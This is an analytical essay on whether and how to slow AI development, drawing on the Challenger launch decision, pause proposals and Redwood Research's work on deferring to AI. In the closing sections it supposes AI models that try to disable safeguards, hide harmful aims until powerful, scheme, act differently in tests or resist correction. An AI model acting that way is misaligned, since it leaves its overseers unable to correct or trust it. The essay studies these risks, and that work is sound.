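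Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. He would like a waiting period longer than 60 to 90 days, and he thinks Amodei relies too little on an agreement with China. They also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei would let the government block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but expects bitter disputes over each decision because the science of risk assessment is so weak. He has more confidence in limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which officials could enforce without first agreeing on whether a particular model is safe.

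*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) questions Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices to attract the same employees and customers. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens, but he considers Anthropic's own practices "woefully inadequate" and points out that by staying in front, the company also pushes competitors to build dangerous systems sooner. Amodei acknowledges this tension and says that a company can have some of the same influence from second place. Mowshowitz notes that this weakens the argument for leading.

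OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August, the kind of action its framework requires for a "Critical" model. According to Mills, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has also promoted a proposal by the company's chief scientist to limit AI development across the industry. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has been willing to delay briefly on its own while calling for longer delays that would apply to everyone.

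### Obstacles to slowing down together

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. In September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their argument that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption.

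Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help considerably because Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on strong evidence about its competitors' models and safeguards, and the companies may be reluctant to exchange that evidence if it could later be used against them in court. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem by checking each company separately and publishing only whether it meets a common standard.

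Governments have so far avoided setting such a standard. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a company can sign it without changing the point at which it would hold back a model. Shared warnings could help the signatories learn about failures sooner, but Anthropic will not learn from them whether all its competitors have strong safeguards. It would need to know that before its commitment to match them took effect.

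## The risks of acting on doubt, in both directions

None of the releases described in the previous section has led to a catastrophe. Some of the systems may still have been wrongly cleared as safe, because some harms appear late and others need conditions that have not yet arisen. Acting on doubt can also change what people believe and which choices they still have, so a mistake in either direction can make the next decision worse.

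### Systems that are hard to withdraw

A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but it can't undo the harm the chatbot has already done. Withdrawal may also become much harder once people depend on a system. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) describes how this could happen. An organisation gives an AI system more work because it is fast and cheap, then rearranges its other work around the system, which makes the system even more useful. The paper is theoretical and contains no measurements, but companies often struggle to replace ordinary software for the same reason.

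Suppose a developer with a loss ratio of 20 releases a system, and within two years hospitals and banks have dismissed the staff who used to do its work. If the system is safe, withdrawing it would now do four times as much harm as never releasing it would have done. If the harm from an unsafe system is unchanged, the loss ratio falls to 5 and the action threshold rises from 4.8% to 17%. A 10% chance that the system is unsafe would have justified stopping the release but does not justify withdrawing it.

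Wider use also gives rare failures more chances to occur. If each action has a one in a million chance of causing irreversible harm, and failures are independent, a million actions have a 63% chance of causing it at least once. Shu and Wei warn that organisations often mistake a low error rate per action for a low overall risk.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger took off on 28 January 1986. Two solid-fuel boosters, which nobody could shut down once lit, lifted it from the pad. The company Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside.

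Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) describes the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah had learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C). The worst leak of soot past a primary seal had occurred a year earlier, on the flight with the coldest seals so far, about 53°F (12°C). That evening the engineers held a teleconference with NASA managers.

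Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber hardens and takes longer to seal a joint, like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. The delay mattered because the joint opened as pressure built up inside the booster. Thiokol expected the secondary seal to work during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition but gave it only a slight chance after 330 milliseconds, so there might be no backup if the primary seal failed late.

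Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify the danger. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so cold might not be the cause. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left far more soot. He had been trying to get better data on the rubber since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended not launching with seals below 53°F, because no shuttle had flown with colder ones.

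George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. He recalled also objecting that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty.

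During the break, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

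The next morning a joint in the right-hand booster leaked. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, when such reviews normally required proof that it was safe. Nobody had announced this change in the burden of proof, and Lund said he realised only days later that the roles had switched. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, said at the hearing that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held even on that flight.

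The Challenger engineers did not need to prove that launching in the cold was unsafe. If losing the crew and the shuttle was 1,000 times as bad as waiting for a warmer day, an extra risk of about 0.1% from the cold was enough reason to wait. The inconclusive data could not rule out a risk that small.

The officials responsible for the final decision never made this comparison, because nobody told them about the engineers' objections. The managers on the call thought they had resolved the matter at their own level. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the objections.

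Thiokol and NASA could also have learned more from data they already had. The Presidential Commission plotted seal damage against temperature twice, first for only the damaged flights and then for all flights. The first plot had no clear pattern. In the second, all four flights with seals at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. The engineers could therefore have resolved much of their doubt that night by including the undamaged flights.

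### Why 24 successes were weak evidence

Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

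The shuttle's record was weak evidence for choosing between these estimates. The probability of 24 successes in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.79, so the whole record was about as informative as one clean series of tests in the running example. The wider record of solid-fuel rockets was more useful. About 1 in 25 had failed, and Feynman thought that great care might bring this below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

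Many of the successful flights still showed signs of trouble. The designers had not expected the seals to erode, but some came back eroded through a third of their radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a test seal had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

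An AI developer could make the same mistake if its monitoring blocks a model's attempt to disable a safeguard and the developer records the incident only as a success. The incident is evidence that the monitoring can work, but it is also evidence that the model tries to disable safeguards, which is more important.

The earlier flights were also weak evidence about a much colder one. The launch director put the temperature for Challenger at 31°F (−1°C), 22 degrees below the previous limit, and no number of flights in warm weather could show how the shuttle's seals would behave near freezing.

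### How damage became acceptable

NASA had a rule that might have stopped the flights. In June 1985, engineers examining a recovered booster found that a primary seal had never sealed and that the secondary one had eroded. The damage to the primary seal was almost twice the maximum their model allowed. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, so each later flight needed either a fix or a good reason to think the problem would not recur. He then waived it for every flight, six times in a row before Challenger's last. The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials in charge of launches apparently did not know the constraint existed.

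In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, new edition 2015), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the "normalization of deviance". Her later chapter *System Effects* describes how it happened. Some signals were mixed because a flight with less damage or none often followed a damaged one, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others seemed weak because their circumstances looked unlikely to recur. Eventually damage became so common that people took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as expected.

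The formal reviews did not break this pattern, because senior reviewers depended on the project teams' analysis. Each time a team judged the damage acceptable, reviewers relied partly on that conclusion in the next review. Staff were also reassured by having followed every rule. Schedule pressure made NASA less willing to halt flights for ambiguous problems, although NASA did halt them for clear ones, such as a cracked fuel duct.

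Feynman compared relying on earlier flights to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot. Vaughan, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, insists that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because the engineers' analysis had convinced them that it was safe to fly. Both can be right, since people could believe the shuttle was safe even though their evidence did not support that belief.

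People chose to study Challenger because it exploded, so the case can't show how often engineers' objections turn out to be correct. Hardy testified that the discussion that night was not unusual. But in 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven, after many flights on which foam had broken off and struck the shuttle. Vaughan traces both accidents to the same pattern. NASA set up a new safety office after Challenger, but it lacked direct authority over safety staff at the individual centres, who were still funded by the programmes they oversaw. An AI company could easily repeat this arrangement when it sets up an internal safety team.

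### How pauses can fail

If Thiokol's first recommendation had stood, NASA could have launched on a warmer day. A pause in AI development would be harder to arrange and to end. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. He calls them plausible but gives no probabilities, and a single pause would not do harm in all 14 ways. For example, a pause too weakly enforced to stop secret projects is unlikely to create a worldwide police state.

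A pause could come too early. If nothing bad happened, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Bostrom's model of safety progress gives another reason to pause later. Six months of work before a system exists, at his rate of 5% a year, would remove about 2.5% of the risk. Six months of work starting when the system first exists would remove about 34% in his fast-progress scenario, if the burst of progress he assumes occurred.

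Lifland wants to pause as soon as possible anyway, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He also welcomes Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day waiting period as practice for longer ones. The evidence is mixed on whether ignored warnings discredit later ones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading company complied. Yet by 2026 the head of Anthropic was calling for slower development.

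Work could also move elsewhere, perhaps to less careful companies, secret programmes or a military exempt from the pause. This concern is partly well founded, since Lifland says the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks necessary, which is why he wants an international agreement. The assumption that whoever took the lead would be less careful is more speculative.

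Suppose a developer's system has a 20% risk of catastrophe now and would have a 10% risk after a year's pause, but a rival with a 30% risk might launch first. If the overall risk depends only on which system launches first, pausing lowers it if the chance of being overtaken is below 50%. Whether to pause therefore depends on the length of the pause and the size of the developer's lead, and a short pause can be worthwhile even if a long one would not be.

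AI might advance suddenly when a pause ended. If computing power quadrupled every year while training stopped, developers would have 16 times as much after two years, along with better algorithms. Bostrom fears that the resulting jump would be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between. Lifland's proposals would reduce this problem by restricting AI research and the computing power it uses, as well as training runs. Governments could also raise the limit on training in steps rather than remove it all at once. Hardware and algorithms would very probably continue to improve during a pause that covered only training runs, but nobody has tested whether a sudden jump would be worse than reaching the same systems earlier.

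A temporary pause might never end, because each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition would probably prevent it, but he worries more about a pause controlled by a single dominant company or by an international body with wide discretion.

The recombinant DNA moratorium ended after about a year, but the United States' 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over land, imposed mainly because of noise, was still in force half a century later. Lifland would hold back dangerous AI systems until researchers knew with high confidence how to build them safely, unless negotiations with China failed. Researchers might never reach that confidence. An expiry date would force a new decision, though decision-makers could still keep renewing the pause forever.

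Finally, enforcing a pause might require giving the enforcers too much power. Bostrom warns that a strong system of control could push the world towards totalitarianism. Advocates of a pause can reply that inspecting a few very large data centres is far less intrusive than watching ordinary computer users, and that international inspectors already visit nuclear facilities without governing the host countries. Bostrom also suggests that inspectors could check that the largest American and Chinese AI centres were idle during a short joint pause. The danger is greater with a long pause, because dangerous systems might eventually run on cheap hardware, and enforcers would then have to monitor many more people or give up.

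Bostrom's comparison of three kinds of pause shows how much these dangers depend on who imposes it:

| Kind of pause | What ends it | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | A competitor catches up, probably within months | The lead may be too short to be useful |
| One government imposes a moratorium | A political decision | Bureaucracy, military exemptions, abuse of power, lasting too long |
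| Governments agree on a prohibition | A joint decision, or the agreement breaks down | Cheating, permanent abandonment, excessive enforcement |

A government could instead allow each system once it meets a safety standard. Amodei has proposed mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Bostrom thinks such standards may in theory be better than a ban but may be hard to specify precisely. NASA had this difficulty too. Its launch rules set no temperature limit for the seals, so Mulloy could truthfully testify that launching Challenger had broken none of the rules.

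### Drastic action by one party

Someone who is convinced that others are about to cause a catastrophe may feel entitled to stop them by any means. Bostrom warns that agitation for a pause could radicalise some people or make them violent. A government might likewise attack a rival's data centres.

The unilateralist's curse is especially severe here because so many people could act. If 1,000 people could each sabotage a laboratory, and each had a 0.1% chance of wrongly concluding that this was justified, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would reach that conclusion. Whoever acted would probably be among those who most overestimated the danger or their own ability to prevent it.

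Even someone who was right about the danger would need good reason to think drastic action would reduce it. Sabotaging one company might give the lead to a less careful one, or gain only a few days, as Lifland estimates for Anthropic's training delay. Violence could turn the public against people who warn about AI, and an attack by one nuclear power on another could start a war. Bostrom thinks even a peaceful campaign might lead AI companies to band together defensively and push safety researchers aside, though he offers no evidence.

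The Challenger engineers had a much safer way to act alone. One of them could have bypassed his managers and told the launch director about the objections. If he had been wrong, NASA would have lost a day or so, and the decision would still have been made by the people responsible for it. An employee who reports a hidden danger to a board or regulator may also be wrong, but others can check her claim before anything irreversible happens.

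### Limited release and internal use

A developer can learn about real use from a limited release, but by the rule of three, n uses without harm are still consistent with a harm rate of up to about 3/n. At that rate, a next stage twice as large would produce about six harmful outcomes, and one 100 times as large would produce about 300. Expanding in small steps therefore limits the damage from any failure short of a catastrophe, provided people notice the failure before the next stage begins.

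A trial is most informative when the next stage differs from it only in size. A developer that also gives the system access to bank accounts or laboratory equipment is moving outside its experience, as NASA did when it launched Challenger in the cold. A system with harmful aims might also behave well until it had enough power to succeed, in which case its good behaviour when the stakes were low would be no evidence of how it would behave when they were high.

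Raising the stakes gradually helps only if a system with an undetectable fault sometimes acts too soon and reveals it. In the running example, if such a system had a 10% chance of revealing its fault at each of five stages, passing all five would lower the risk from the floor of 3.6% to about 2.2%. If it never acts too soon, the risk stays at 3.6%. The developer has no obvious way to tell which assumption is right.

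Using a model only inside the company reduces the risk that outsiders will misuse it and lets expert staff watch it closely. But as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged, this does not make the model safe. A model that writes the company's code and helps train its successors may have more opportunity to do lasting harm than one that answers customers' questions. The company can switch the model off, but may not find every change the model made or be able to remove a flaw that has passed into later models.

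Internal use is therefore a low-stakes trial only if the company limits the harm the model could do. It can restrict what the model has access to, have people or other systems check the model's work, and keep it out of research on new models at first. Good behaviour under these restrictions is useful evidence about how the model will behave on similar tasks, but much weaker evidence about how it would behave without them.

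### Conditions for withdrawal

A developer can decide before release what evidence would make it withdraw a system. This makes a later warning harder to explain away, though it produces no new information. The constraint on the shuttle's seals failed partly because Mulloy, who had to get the boosters ready to fly, could waive it himself. Someone who isn't responsible for the schedule should control such a condition, and every waiver should go to the people who approve the release.

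The definition of failure also needs to be protected from gradual loosening. Feynman describes how NASA relaxed its rules for turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. It had originally allowed a part to run for only half as long as two samples had run without failure. When blades began to crack, it let them run until the earliest time at which cracks had been found. Officials then argued that the system was still safe if only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. An AI developer could do much the same by reclassifying each new kind of misbehaviour as harmless.

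Applying even a well-protected condition may do too much harm once people depend on the system. In the earlier example, dependence raised the threshold for withdrawal from 4.8% to 17%. If the developer had promised to withdraw the system at 4.8%, keeping the promise at 10% would do more expected harm than breaking it. The developer can avoid this conflict by limiting the harm that withdrawal would cause, for instance by maintaining an older system as a replacement and requiring critical users to have a backup.

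### Letting AI systems judge safety

As AI systems become faster and more capable, developers may hand safety decisions over to them. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building better-aligned successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. It argues that avoiding such deference will become increasingly uncompetitive. It also argues that *control* (measures that would prevent a catastrophe even if a system were trying to cause one) will eventually become impossible with sufficiently capable systems.

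If people must defer to AI systems, Redwood Research recommends choosing ones only slightly more capable than the task requires, because weaker systems are easier to check and less likely to be scheming. The group hopes that a good enough first generation would make the next one more trustworthy, so that mistakes shrink over time.

The overall risk across successive generations of AI systems depends heavily on whether the risk falls from one generation to the next. If each generation has a 5% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that ten in a row go well is about 60%. If the first has a 5% chance and the risk halves with each later generation, it is about 90%. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this self-correction is real, but says it is unclear how easy it would be to achieve.

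The group tentatively estimates that, after a good start, the AI systems would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over other dangers. This assumes that the first systems are good enough. If the chance of that is 70%, a 90% chance of success afterwards gives only 63% overall. The post also mostly sets aside scheming and systems that behave differently in tests as separate problems. A developer that can't rule these out has not met the conditions for relying on the rest of the plan.

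Asking an AI system whether it is safe does not help, because a deceptive system would say yes as readily as a safe one. The system's work can still be valuable if people can check it. For example, it might find a flaw in a safety argument that experts can confirm. Relying on conclusions that nobody can check would repeat the weakness of NASA's reviews.

Partial deference would let a developer keep more choices open by trusting AI systems with some tasks while people kept making the strategic decisions. The developer would learn how the systems perform on work that people can check, but not on the work that people can't check, which is the main reason for full deference. Shu and Wei suggest that AI systems should never have authority to make irreversible decisions, direct control of critical resources, or the power to expand their own permissions without outside approval. They argue that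 people could then stay in charge without proving that a system is always right. But their result assumes that these limits hold, and they expect pressure for efficiency to weaken the limits over time.

Full deference to AI systems may be impossible to reverse. Redwood Research suggests that systems no more capable than top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast, so a month of their work could amount to more than two years of human work. People who tried to take back control after that month might not understand what the systems had built. Redwood Research wants the systems to remain open to human correction, but if they were not, people might discover this only when they tried to correct them. It therefore says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that gaining more time for safety work would be far better. But if no more time is available, it thinks full deference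 is probably the best remaining strategy.
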